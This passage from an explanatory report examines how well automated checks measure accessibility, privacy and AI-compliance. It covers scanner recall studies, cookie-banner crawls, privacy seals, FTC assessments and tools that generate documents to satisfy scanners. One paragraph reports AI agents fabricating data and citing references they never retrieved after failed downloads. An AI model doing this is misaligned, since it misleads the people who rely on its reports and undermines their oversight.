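| Visible marker on the selected item | 7,312 | 0% |
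| No place where keyboard users get stuck | 377 | 0% |
| All criteria | 294,958 | 57% |

The same audits also support a much lower figure, since the tools found issues under only 16 of the 50 criteria, or 32 per cent. Contrast is just one of those 50 criteria, but in Deque's count of issues it makes up 30 per cent of the total and 44 per cent of those the tools found. Excluding contrast from both the total and the issues found would reduce the tools' share from 57 to 46 per cent.

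Deque prefers to count issues because developers usually have to fix them one at a time, so ten unlabelled form fields take more work than one. The count is useful for planning repairs but is a poor measure of whether someone can use the page. A reader may manage with a dozen slightly pale captions, but a single place where keyboard focus gets stuck can stop someone who can't use a mouse from buying anything.

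The 57 per cent also depends on the pages Deque examined, which came from customers' first audits, so many easily detected errors were probably still there. If those customers fixed everything the tools found, the next scan would be clean, but 125,716 issues would remain, or nearly ten per page. The total also leaves out anything that both the tools and Deque's testers missed, so the tools' true share is probably lower.

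The word "issues" is also ambiguous. In *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, Adrian Roselli, a consultant who does manual reviews, reports on a Twitter poll that asked what people understood by a claim that a tool finds a certain percentage of issues. Of 206 respondents, 43 per cent chose WCAG success criteria and 38 per cent chose the tool's own list. Deque's figure uses neither definition. Roselli advises buyers to ask vendors for theirs.

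He also reports Steve Faulkner's criticism that Deque's figure falls to 31 per cent without the parsing criterion, which covered errors in a page's code and which WCAG 2.2 has dropped. But by Deque's counts, the tools still found 138,105 of 260,470 issues without parsing, or 53 per cent. Averaging the percentages in the remaining rows of Deque's table gives a figure close to 31 per cent, but this method gives a rare criterion as much weight as contrast. Dropping parsing therefore explains little of the difference between the two figures.

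### Tests against a known list of faults

Roselli made his own comparison in January 2023 and repeated the result in a 2025 post, *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat!*. He reviewed a popular site's home page by hand and found 37 failures under 18 criteria. The four free tools he ran on the same page each found between zero and five. The tools missed both problems he rated critical. One of these problems was that enlarging the page to 200 per cent pushed the last item of the navigation menu off the screen, where users could not reach it.

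These results come from one page and one reviewer, and Roselli acknowledges that nobody checked his work and that he may have been overzealous. He also counted a fault once even if it affected 28 links, while Deque would count each instance on the page. Axe flagged two of his 37 distinct failures, or 5 per cent. Adding up the instances in his lists gives about 185, of which axe flagged 23, or 12 per cent. Counting instances therefore more than doubles axe's share, but it missed most of the faults by either method.

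Equal Entry, a company that sells manual testing, built a 31-page online shop with 104 deliberate defects, including at least one for each of 47 criteria. Its *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility* reports that six commercial and free scanners found between 4 and 11 of the defects. The best scanner found 11 and made two false reports, while the worst found four and reported 474 problems that didn't exist.

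Equal Entry planted each defect once and spread the defects across the criteria, so common faults got no extra weight, which lowers the percentages. Evinced, a competitor of the tested vendors, paid for the study, which did not include Evinced's tools. Equal Entry did not publish scores for named products because many vendors' terms of use forbid publishing benchmarks.

| Source | What it counts | Share found by tools |
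|---|---|---|
| Deque | Issues on customers' pages | 57% |
| Deque | Criteria with at least one automated finding | 32% |
| Vigo and colleagues | Violations | 14–38% |
| Roselli | Distinct failures on one home page | 0–14% |
| Equal Entry | Planted defects, each present once | 4–11% |

Deque gains if automated testing looks effective, while Roselli and Equal Entry gain if it doesn't. Their results can all be accurate because each describes a different mix of faults. A site owner can't use any of the percentages to work out what share of the faults on a particular page a tool will find.

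Tools also give different results for the same page. Lempola and colleagues ran three on the front page of a Finnish electronics shop. IBM's checker flagged 41 issues, WAVE flagged 12 and LERA flagged three. Together the three tools cover 37 of the 78 criteria, but a criterion counts as covered if there is even one test for it.

### Language models as testers

A language model that can process images could compare the pharmacy's label with its description. Some newer systems also operate the page, so they can test whether it works with a keyboard.

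In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) assigned a separate AI agent to each of 40 criteria and gave it written instructions and tools such as a simulated keyboard. They tested the agents on saved pages from 11 scholarly platforms that experts had audited. Each of the 250 records paired a page with a criterion, and in 78 of them the experts had reported a violation. The agents found 67 of these violations, while axe-core found 28. The agents also found nine of ten keyboard problems that both axe-core and a model without interactive tools had missed.

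The agents' precision was 56 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for axe-core. Some of the agents' apparent false positives may be real problems, though, because the researchers treated a criterion as satisfied if the audit report didn't mention it.

These figures allow a rough calculation of what a clean result is worth, using the likelihood ratio introduced earlier.

| | axe-core | Agents |
|---|---|---|
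| Reported violations found, of 78 | 28 | 67 |
| Findings not in the experts' reports | About 3 | About 53 |
| Chance of no reported violation before the test | 69% | 69% |
| The same chance after a clean result | About 77% | About 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | About 1.5 | About 4.9 |

A clean result from axe-core raises the chance that the page meets a criterion by only about 8 percentage points, much like the pass in the invented logging example. A failure is far more informative, since nine out of ten of axe-core's findings matched the experts' reports. The agents' clean results are more informative than axe-core's, but someone has to sort through many doubtful warnings.

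A second system achieved both high recall and high precision on a narrower task. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) covers ten criteria that often require manual testing, such as visible focus and error messages. On 197 expert-labelled cases from 54 real pages, the system found 79 per cent of the errors with 93 per cent precision. The best existing checker based on a language model found 44 per cent, and the best general-purpose web agent found 36 per cent.

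The researchers also tested which parts of their system helped, using 682 small test cases gathered or generated during development. The existing checker they started from found 31 per cent of the errors, and 39 per cent of its findings were false. Adding detailed written rules for judging each criterion brought most of the gain in recall, raising it to 64 per cent, but 31 per cent of the findings were still false. Also letting the model operate the page brought most of the drop in false findings, cutting them to 9 per cent, and raised recall to 76 per cent.

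Changing the language model can also change the result. *AccessGuru* (2025) describes a checker that combines axe with a language model to find faults of meaning. When Zhong and colleagues ran it with four models, the share of false findings varied by up to 26.5 percentage points. Their own system's results varied little between models. But they were evaluating a system they had built, and they tested it on ten criteria, so its 79 per cent doesn't apply to WCAG as a whole.

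### Barriers the guidelines leave out

Even a perfect test of every WCAG criterion would miss some of the barriers that people encounter. For *Guidelines Are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power and colleagues asked 32 blind people to carry out tasks on 16 websites and recorded 1,383 problems. The success criteria of WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4 per cent of them. On some sites, the developers had used a technique that WCAG recommends, but users still had the problem it was meant to solve.

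The study is old and included only blind users. Later versions of WCAG added criteria, so the share could be different today. But some barriers are hard to express as a property of a page. In a comment under WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026), a volunteer who adapts computers for people with disabilities describes cookie pop-ups. Each pop-up might satisfy WCAG on its own, but someone who needs 10 to 15 seconds to move the pointer to a button must do so on almost every new site, and the buttons are in a different place each time.

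If tools find 14 to 38 per cent of violations, and violations account for half of users' problems, the tools would detect roughly 7 to 19 per cent of the problems. With Deque's 57 per cent, the result would be about 29 per cent. The true figure could be well outside either estimate, because the calculation combines studies of different websites and assumes that tools are equally good at finding violations that trouble users and those that don't, which neither study tested.

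### Pages with more accessibility markup

ARIA is a set of attributes that developers add to a page's code to describe its parts to screen readers. If a developer builds a button from a plain box, adding role="button" makes a screen reader announce it as a button, but the box needs separate code to respond to the Enter key. A scanner could easily treat the attribute as a sign of care for disabled users.

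On average, pages with ARIA have more detected errors than pages without it. *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) gives the averages from WebAIM's February 2026 scan, which can be compared with earlier years. The 2022 numbers below are calculated from WebAIM's statement that pages with ARIA had 70 per cent more errors, or 23 extra per page.

| Scan | Errors per page with ARIA | Errors per page without ARIA |
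|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 56 | About 33 |
| 2025 | 57 | 27 |
| 2026 | 59 | 42 |

Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) concludes from the latest figures that "wrong ARIA is worse than no ARIA". That is plausible for individual mistakes. In the 2025 scan, for example, 35 per cent of ARIA menus introduced barriers because they lacked necessary markup or interactions. But as WebAIM warns, the averages can't show that ARIA caused the difference between pages with and without it, because pages that use ARIA are also more complex.

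Suppose, with invented numbers, that simple pages have 30 errors each and complex pages have 70, whether or not they use ARIA. Pages without ARIA would average 42 errors if 30 per cent of them were complex, and pages with ARIA would average 59 if 73 per cent were complex. This reproduces the 2026 gap even though ARIA has no effect on either kind of page. Advertising, third-party components and the skill of the developers could distort the comparison in the same way.

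The gap's history is another reason for caution. The average for pages with ARIA has barely changed since 2022, so most of the change in the gap comes from the shrinking minority of pages without it, which may come from different kinds of sites each year.

Pages rewarded by a scanner for using ARIA would have more detected errors on average, even if ARIA itself were harmless. To measure ARIA's effect, researchers would have to compare pages of similar size and purpose, or add ARIA to some pages at random and watch people use them.

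Page size also affects how WebAIM's overall trend looks. Average errors per page rose 10 per cent, from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026. Elements per page rose about 14 per cent, from 1,257 to 1,437, so errors per element fell slightly. WebAIM prefers the count per page because a developer can lower the number of errors per element by adding harmless elements, without removing any barriers.

### A perfect score for an unusable page

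Lighthouse, Google's free testing tool, uses axe-core to give a page an accessibility score out of 100. In 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović set out to make a page as inaccessible as possible while keeping a perfect score. His article, *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, starts with a simple, accessible page that has a heading, a link, some text and a small form.

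His finished page scores 100 in Lighthouse, even though a single attribute hides all of it from screen readers. He also removes the outline that shows keyboard users where they are, and blocks every key. For people who use Windows' high-contrast mode, he gives the text the same colour as the background. He removes the mouse pointer, disables clicking and makes the page 97 per cent transparent. A very small font size stops readers from switching to Safari's simplified reading view.

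By October 2021, Lighthouse had begun to detect two of these tricks, hiding the page and making its text transparent. Matuzović got around the first check by taking the page's links and form fields out of the keyboard tab order, and around the second by using a different command to make the text transparent.

The page scored 100 although nobody can use it, so that score does not guarantee that a page is usable. The page is weak evidence of how often real pages with that score are unusable, because almost nobody makes their own site unusable on purpose. Matuzović uses Lighthouse and axe-core regularly, and he points out that Lighthouse displays a note next to the score recommending manual tests.

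### The order against accessiBe

accessiBe went further than offering a score. It sold a plug-in called accessWidget and claimed that it could make any website comply with WCAG. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a complaint calling these claims false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The complaint alleged that, on some sites, the plug-in had failed to fix basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions.

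The FTC finalized its order in April 2025 by a 3–0 vote. The order required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant or keep it compliant. This was a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations, and the company may still sell the plug-in.

The order binds only accessiBe, but the FTC based its complaint on a general law against deceptive business practices. A vendor that told American customers its scanner made them compliant with some other standard could face the same demand for evidence. In *The web got harder to navigate this year*, accessiBe itself now recommends building accessibility into a site from the start instead of patching it afterwards.

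## Privacy: notices, labels, seals and audits compared with data flows

Personal data usually has to cross a network to reach an advertiser, and anyone who controls the browser or phone can record the data it sends. Researchers can then compare that data with what the user chose or what the company declared.

### Recording the traffic

Suppose a visitor to an online pharmacy clicks "Reject all" on its cookie banner. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, often to recognise the same person later. To test whether the refusal worked, a researcher opens the site in a clean browser, clicks the button, visits a few more pages and records every cookie and every request to another company's server. The researcher then repeats the visit twice, first accepting cookies and then leaving the banner untouched, and clears the browser before each visit so that a cookie left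 over from the visit with consent is not mistaken for a violation in the visit without it. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) adds a test for people who accept and later withdraw their consent. Withdrawing it can require following several links once the banner has closed.

In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) tested children's apps on phones running a modified version of Android that recorded each time an app read protected data, such as the phone's location. A second tool captured what each app sent over the internet, including most encrypted traffic. A program called the Monkey tapped and swiped at random for ten minutes per app, and with eight phones the team could test about 1,000 apps a day. They searched the traffic for each phone's known identifiers, including scrambled versions, since a scrambled serial number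 can still identify a single phone.

In a trial on 401 apps, the Monkey's random tapping missed 34 per cent of the data flows, while a human tester missed 20 per cent. A recorded transmission did happen, but a clean recording may only mean that the Monkey never reached the relevant screen. The recording also stops at the recipient's server, so it can't show what an advertising company does with the data.

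The same experiment shows that checking an app's declarations can give a very different result from observing its behaviour. An Android app that may ask for the phone's location must declare this. Of 5,855 apps, 706 declared it, 235 read the location during the test, and 184 sent it to someone. A scanner that looked only for the declaration would flag almost four times as many apps as the researchers saw sending location data. It could also miss apps that find the location another way. Thirty-seven apps from the developer BabyBus didn't read the location through Android's permission system but sent hardware and network details to an analytics company, and the name or address of a nearby Wi-Fi hotspot can reveal where a phone is.

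### Cookie banners

EU law requires a site to get consent before it uses cookies for advertising or analytics ("tracking cookies"). In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) built a crawler that finds a site's cookie banner, classifies its buttons and clicks through its settings. They ran it on about 97,000 sites popular in 15 European countries. A second model sorted the cookies by purpose, and they counted a site as tracking only if it set at least two tracking cookies, so that a single misclassified cookie would not lead to a false accusation.

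The crawler found a reject button on 16,231 sites, and 65.4 per cent of them set tracking cookies after it clicked the button. Of the 48,843 sites with a banner, 73.4 per cent set tracking cookies before the visitor did anything.

Bouhoula and colleagues checked 500 random sites by hand. The crawler had reported 54 of them for ignoring a refusal, and 49 of those reports were right, a precision of 90.7 per cent. It had missed 29 other sites that ignored refusals, so its recall was 62.8 per cent. Removing the expected false reports would lower the 65.4 per cent figure to about 59, but adding the missed violations could raise it again. These are potential violations, because a regulator would have to examine each site before imposing a fine.

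The researchers also compared sites by popularity.

| Popularity rank in the country | Tracking cookies but no banner | Accept button but no reject button | Tracking cookies after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.4% | 54.6% | 70.1% |
| 10,000 | 34.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| 100,000 | 49.2% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| 500,000 | 55.8% | 63.8% | 57.2% |

The most popular sites were the most likely to have a banner with a reject button, and also the most likely to ignore it. Ranking the four groups by their banners would therefore put the group that most often ignores refusals first. Popular sites probably have both better legal advice and more advertising partners, which would produce this pattern even if adding a reject button doesn't lead to more tracking.

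The gap is even larger between two ways of measuring whether sites ignore refusals. Many sites use the advertising industry's Transparency and Consent Framework, a common format for storing a visitor's choice and passing it on. Matte and others compared the stored record with the visitor's choice and found ignored refusals on 5 per cent of sites using the framework. Bouhoula and colleagues later looked at the cookies themselves and found ignored refusals on 81.9 per cent of such sites. Some of the difference may come from timing, since Bouhoula and colleagues suspect that more cautious companies had left the framework between the two studies. But a site can also record a refusal correctly and keep tracking, and a check that reads only the record would pass it.

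According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), when a visitor opts out, a site still makes its usual requests to online advertising companies. It attaches a note that the visitor has opted out and relies on those companies to discard the data they receive.

Refusing cookies still reduces tracking on average, compared with accepting them. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), which studies how banners affect blind and low-vision users, counts requests to known trackers rather than counting cookies. Sites with a banner made an average of 43.4 such requests before the visitor chose, 44.5 after a refusal and 218.5 after an acceptance. That is about 80 per cent fewer requests after refusal than after acceptance, although the averages may cover different sites.

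In the same crawl, tracking rose above its starting level on 62 per cent of the 602 sites where the refusal went through. This figure measures something different from the 65.4 per cent from 2024. It counts any rise, even by one request, but not sites that tracked heavily from the start and continued without an increase. A regulator deciding where to act would want the number of requests as well as the share of sites.

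### App-store labels and generated policies

Google has required Android apps in its store to carry a Data safety section since 2022, according to *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (2025). Developers fill in a form stating which of 14 types of data, such as location, contacts and messages, their app collects and which it shares. Even apps that collect nothing must have the section. *KeyDroid* (2025) cites a May 2023 count in which only 46.8 per cent of apps reported any data, and adds that the share with a label had risen significantly a year later but was still well short of what Google requires.

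Software can quickly find a missing privacy label, but finding a false one takes much more work. Two studies, *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) and *PrivPRISM* (2026), compare labels with the same apps' privacy policies. If the label leaves out location data and the policy mentions it, at least one of them is probably wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because the developer wrote both and may have forgotten the same tracker twice. As *Disclosure Divergence* points out, nobody systematically checks either document against apps' behaviour at scale. Google could often make this check, according to *KeyDroid*, and can block an app's updates or remove it from the store if it finds a discrepancy.

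Policy generators can make agreement between an app's privacy policy and its label even less informative. They typically ask the developer what the app collects and turn the answers into a policy. If the developer doesn't know that an advertising library sends the phone's serial number abroad, the policy will omit that transfer, however complete its headings are. If the developer then uses the policy to fill in the store's form, the label will match the policy and repeat the omission.

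Reyes and colleagues came closer to comparing declarations with traffic, though the apps they tested predate the Data safety section. To join Google's Designed for Families programme, each developer had agreed that its apps complied with COPPA, an American law restricting the collection of data from children under 13. The law often requires a parent's verifiable consent, which an app can't have obtained if it sends the data in response to random taps. Of the 5,855 apps tested, 4.8 per cent shared location or contact details without consent, and 40 per cent sent personal information without reasonable security. In total, about 57 per cent potentially violated the law. Some may have qualified for exemptions that recorded traffic can't reveal, such as the one for collecting an identifier only to keep the service running.

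Many of these apps contained a setting meant to protect children. Developers who build Facebook's code into an app can send Facebook a flag marking the user as covered by COPPA.

| COPPA flag sent to Facebook | Apps |
|---|---|
| Always true | 75 |
| Always false | 342 |
| Sometimes true, sometimes false | 27 |
| Never sent | 836 |
| Total | 1,280 |

The 342 apps that set the flag to false tell Facebook that the user isn't a child protected by the law, but a tool that searched for the flag's name would probably still find it in them. One developer, Libii, sent another company a similar flag set to "true" from one princess game and "false" from another. The researchers suspect many such errors are unintentional, because developers often misunderstand the outside code they include.

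### Privacy seals

A privacy seal is a badge that a website displays after an outside organisation certifies it. In the 2000s the best known came from TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses, counted the messages that followed, and installed the programs that sites offered to check for spyware. His sample was roughly the half-million most popular sites among users of a large American internet provider.

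| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal appeared on 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.45. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's estimate of the chance that a site was trustworthy from 97.5 to 94.6 per cent.

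Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people it suits least. A famous retailer gains little from a badge because shoppers already trust it. An unknown site that offers "free" gifts in return for an email address may gain many registrations, so it has more reason to pay for one. A strict examination would turn such a site away, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It also earned a fee only from sites it certified. A test address given to one certified gift site received 485 emails a week as a result.

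Complex sites might be more likely both to seek a seal and to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe's result was weaker but still statistically significant. He also found that the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members had grown from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. That trend is less certain because he assumed that the sites had behaved the same way years earlier as they did recently.

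The comparison tests whether the seal meant what an ordinary visitor would take it to mean. It doesn't show that certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe set no limit on how many emails a site could send, so the gift site might have met the written standard in full. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. In its reply, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. If so, the process improved some sites, but certified sites could still have been worse on average than sites that never applied.

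BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its result in the table looks good but rests on three untrustworthy sites and isn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine is negative, though also not significant. His data therefore can't establish that the stricter seal worked. BBBOnLine was also slower, with a backlog of applicants and only 631 certificates issued, and it later closed to new applicants.

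In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, alleging that between 2006 and January 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual website recertifications it promised. Visitors to those sites saw a current seal based on an old review, much like a model card that describes an earlier version of the model. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The final order (FTC, 2015) bars the company from misrepresenting its certification process but doesn't set a standard for how accurate the seals must be.

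### Certified children's apps

COPPA lets organisations approved by the FTC certify children's apps and websites. Certified companies face more lenient enforcement in return for protections that should equal or exceed those the law requires. When Reyes and colleagues ran their tests, seven organisations had this approval, including TRUSTe. Most didn't publish lists of the apps they had certified, so the researchers searched for seals and privacy policies online and found 237 apps.

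| What the researchers recorded | Certified apps | All apps in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent an email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Collected a Wi-Fi hotspot's name or address | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Sent data to services that bar their use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |

Certification made almost no difference on the first two measures, and the certified apps did worse on the other two. Of the 237 certified apps, 24 (10.1 per cent) sent location or contact information without consent, about double the 4.8 per cent in the main test. TRUSTe had certified only 24 apps in the sample, but ten of them sent such information. Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate falls to 6.6 per cent, fairly close to that in the main test. The Children's Advertising Review Unit had certified 66 apps, of which one sent such information. An average across all seven programmes can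 therefore obscure large differences between certifiers.

An article in Bloomberg Law defends the programmes and accuses Serge Egelman, one of the researchers, of a conflict of interest because he founded AppCensus, a company that provides automated scans of apps. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, but it doesn't change what the tests recorded. Whether each transmission broke the law depends on exemptions that the researchers couldn't assess.

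### Assessments of Facebook and Google

Human reviewers can ask questions that no scanner can, but they may also check only whether a document exists. In 2011, Facebook and Google each agreed to a privacy settlement with the FTC that required an outside firm to assess their privacy programmes every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that its privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment, points out that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users.

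CBS News reports that Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, during the assessment period, but that the published report doesn't make clear whether they told PwC. If they didn't, PwC may have worked competently with the information it had, but not knowing about the misuse would still be a serious weakness in a review meant to give the regulator independent knowledge.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, examined what the privacy assessments ordered by the FTC test. Google's assessment covered seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy programme, employees who worked on it and a process for assessing risks. The evidence accepted included a published privacy policy, training for some employees and a form for managers to fill in when a privacy problem arose. Google and Facebook had both chosen attestations,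 in which a company's managers make claims about its controls and the assessor looks for evidence to support them. As far as the redacted reports show, neither company had mapped where its users' data went. Gray considers this mapping to be usually the key part of a privacy audit.

In her password example, an assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to create an account with a weak one. The assessment is a presence check, even when an experienced accountant carries it out, and the audit is a behavioural test.

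Gray relied on heavily redacted documents, so the assessors may have done more than she could see. According to IAPP, she had worked at the FTC before joining DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. But Chris Hoofnagle of Berkeley had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier from reports on Google and the camera maker TRENDnet. In the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, he explains that the assessors evaluate managers' claims, and that many people in policy wrongly think the process is as rigorous as a formal audit.

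The clearest evidence comes from a fault PwC found in how Facebook oversaw phone makers, which got access to users' data after going through a certification process. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that in PwC's first assessment, in 2013, Facebook had produced little evidence of checking what the phone makers told it. For the next two assessments, Facebook replaced that control with one that required phone makers to agree to its data use policy. PwC tested the new control and listed no exceptions. The result improved because Facebook had changed what PwC was testing, and a signed agreement doesn't show what a phone maker does with the data.

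A later FTC order changed the terms. *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), by Facebook's chief privacy officer, explains that the FTC must approve the assessor and that the report must identify any gaps. The first report found gaps and weaknesses, according to MLex. This suggests that an assessor finds more when the order requires it to look for faults, but one report can't show whether users' data is safer.

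### How AI systems differ

The percentages in these studies can't be used to estimate how often AI scanners are wrong. A website earns more from advertising by ignoring refusals, while a company gains much less from a hiring system that keeps no records, even if it would prefer that rejected applicants had no evidence for a lawsuit. EU privacy law also provides an unusually clear test, since setting an advertising cookie without consent is unlawful on any kind of website. There is no equally simple test for whether a hiring system has an "appropriate level" of accuracy.

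Websites are also easier for outsiders to test than hiring systems. Researchers could test 97,000 websites without asking permission because the cookies arrived in their own browser, whereas a hiring system's logs stay on the company's servers.

The mistakes that come from reading code instead of running it depend much less on the law. A search for "human_review" will match the line "human_review = False" in a hiring program, just as a search for Facebook's flag would find the apps that turned it off. A program can also store the recruiter's decision to overrule the ranking and still send the original rejection. And a company that builds on another firm's language model may know as little about what the provider keeps as app developers knew about their advertising libraries.

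Adverse selection is a risk mainly for voluntary badges, such as a scanner's score displayed on a project's page. It matters less for the AI Act's duties, because every provider of a high-risk system has to meet them. But providers can still choose which tool's result to show.

Scanners that let users exclude folders, declare the system's purpose or set the pass mark allow something close to Facebook's change of control. A company that scores 60 per cent in one quarter and 90 per cent in the next may have fixed its software or changed the scanner's settings. Anyone who relies on the score needs the settings from both quarters to tell which.

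## What happens when developers write to the check

Developers can raise a score by changing the scanner's settings or the files it reads. Changing the files may improve the system a great deal or not at all.

### How a score becomes a target

Suppose the hiring company runs a scanner for the first time and gets 58 out of 100. Nobody wrote the code with the scanner in mind, so a missing logging import probably reflects how the team works. Then a customer asks to see the score, and a manager sets the build system to block any release that scores below 80.

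A developer who has to ship on Friday looks for the quickest way to earn points. Adding an import and a short model card takes minutes. Recording every decision with its input, model version and threshold could take weeks, and may earn no more points because the scanner can't distinguish the two. If many teams take the quick route, a pass stops being evidence even if nobody lies, as in the earlier invented example.

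Some tools even recommend the cheap change first. *MCP Server to verify EU AI Act compliance for AI projects*, a package that coding agents can call, ranks tasks by a simple formula:

priority = criticality × (1 ÷ effort)

The first task in the sample plan is to add a file called TRANSPARENCY.md, which is estimated to take one day. The second is to draft a risk management procedure, estimated at three days. If two tasks are equally critical, one that takes a day gets 20 times the priority of one that takes 20 days. This order is sensible for a team that will finish the list, but a team facing a release gate can stop at the pass mark with the long tasks undone.

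### Minimal effort, framing and fabrication

A developer who adds a basic logger and a short, accurate model card just to pass the check is making a minimal but honest effort. The logger might also help someone later.

Strategic framing means choosing defensible statements and settings because of the result they produce. A company might describe a credit-scoring system as "internal tooling", put its decision-making code in a folder the scanner skips, or reword its questionnaire answers until the risk level drops. Fabrication means producing false evidence, such as an accuracy figure that nobody measured or minutes of a review that never took place. Delve's accuser alleges roughly this, and Delve denies it.

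A stricter check can get more work from developers who do the minimum, because a scanner that requires the applicant's score in the log is harder to satisfy with an import line. A stricter check does little about framing, which examiners usually find only by comparing the company's description with how people use the system. To detect fabrication, they need evidence that the company didn't write.

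It can be hard to tell from a file which of these happened. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which presents a tool for repairing code-scanner warnings, notes that developers often suppress warnings with comments or annotations in the code. Some warnings are wrong, so a suppression that looks like gaming may be justified. In one of the paper's examples, following the scanner's advice would have broken the program, and a later version of the scanner stopped giving that warning.

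AI agents can also fabricate evidence without being asked to. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes agents that analyse Earth science data. When a download failed, some agents generated random numbers and stored them under names that suggested real model output. In one audited session, 7 of the 21 references an agent cited had never appeared in its search results. A developer who asks an agent for technical documentation could unknowingly submit false figures to an authority.

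### Tools that write what scanners look for

Complior, a free scanner, has a "fix" command that edits the project it has just scored. *Complior 1.0* (Alex K, 2026), a post promoting the tool, reports a score rising from 47 to 75 in a couple of minutes with no manual edits. The post's example of a release gate is set at 80, so the command alone added 28 of the 33 points needed to pass. Alex K promises start-ups a result that is "enough to pass initial checks".

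Some of Complior's automatic fixes change the program. One wraps calls to OpenAI's models in code that tells users they are dealing with AI, which is an improvement if they weren't told before. Other fixes generate documents, including a risk register and a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is supposed to identify the people a system could harm. Complior can fill in about half the fields in its documents from project data, but someone still has to work out who could be harmed. The 28 extra points combine both kinds of change, so they don't show how much safer the system became.

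Regula also has a "fix" command, which generates scaffolds for its findings. A scaffold is an outline for the developer to complete. Its headings can remind a small team of things it would have forgotten, but the system's records and accuracy don't change until somebody does the work. An untouched scaffold may still satisfy a check for files and headings.

Drako's documentation shows how closely a check and its fix can match. One check looks for a list of the project's AI agents and accepts a `.drako.yaml` file, which Drako's own setup command creates. The list may be useful, but a developer can pass the check just by setting up Drako. For a missing risk assessment, Drako recommends creating `RISK_ASSESSMENT.md` and lists the topics the file should cover, from foreseeable risks to those that remain after mitigation.

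A coding agent could now handle the whole procedure. ArkForge's *Model Context Protocol Server* gives agents tools that generate a model card, a risk management plan and an incident log from templates, summarise the compliance status, and sign the report. The signature and timestamp can prove that nobody has changed the report since it was signed, but a signed report can still be false. An empty incident log is especially hard to interpret, because the company may have had no incidents or may never have recorded any.

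Generated documents can also contain real information about a system. NVIDIA offers a toolkit that reads a repository and writes a full model card, in under a minute for most projects. In NVIDIA's tests, the toolkit filled in 91 per cent of the fields, and 76 per cent of the completed fields were accurate. About 69 per cent of all fields were therefore filled correctly and 22 per cent wrongly, and a check for completeness would count both.

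When NVIDIA removed the existing documentation and left only the code, the toolkit still filled in 61 per cent of the fields, but accuracy fell to 28 per cent. Part of that fall may come from the stricter measure of accuracy NVIDIA used in that test. The toolkit is meant to write "not found" instead of guessing, which helps a team find gaps. Still, it seems to work best for companies that have already documented their models, and those that haven't are the most tempted to rely on it.

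### An attached audit log

AIR Blackbox's "attach" call more plausibly improves the property itself. According to Shotwell, one line adds audit logging, input validation and oversight hooks to several common AI frameworks without changes to the application's own code. A later release adds a command that reconstructs an incident from the log.

In the refused-loan case, such a log would probably have recorded the income the model received and the score it returned. The log would help the investigator even if the developer had added the logger only to do better on the check.

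The vendor's slogan for one of its logging components, "One handler. Full compliance.", greatly overstates what the component does. The log would not contain the application form with the correct income, and it might not record the loan officer's decision if the officer works in another program. An oversight hook lets a person step in, but the bank still has to appoint someone with the time and authority to do so.

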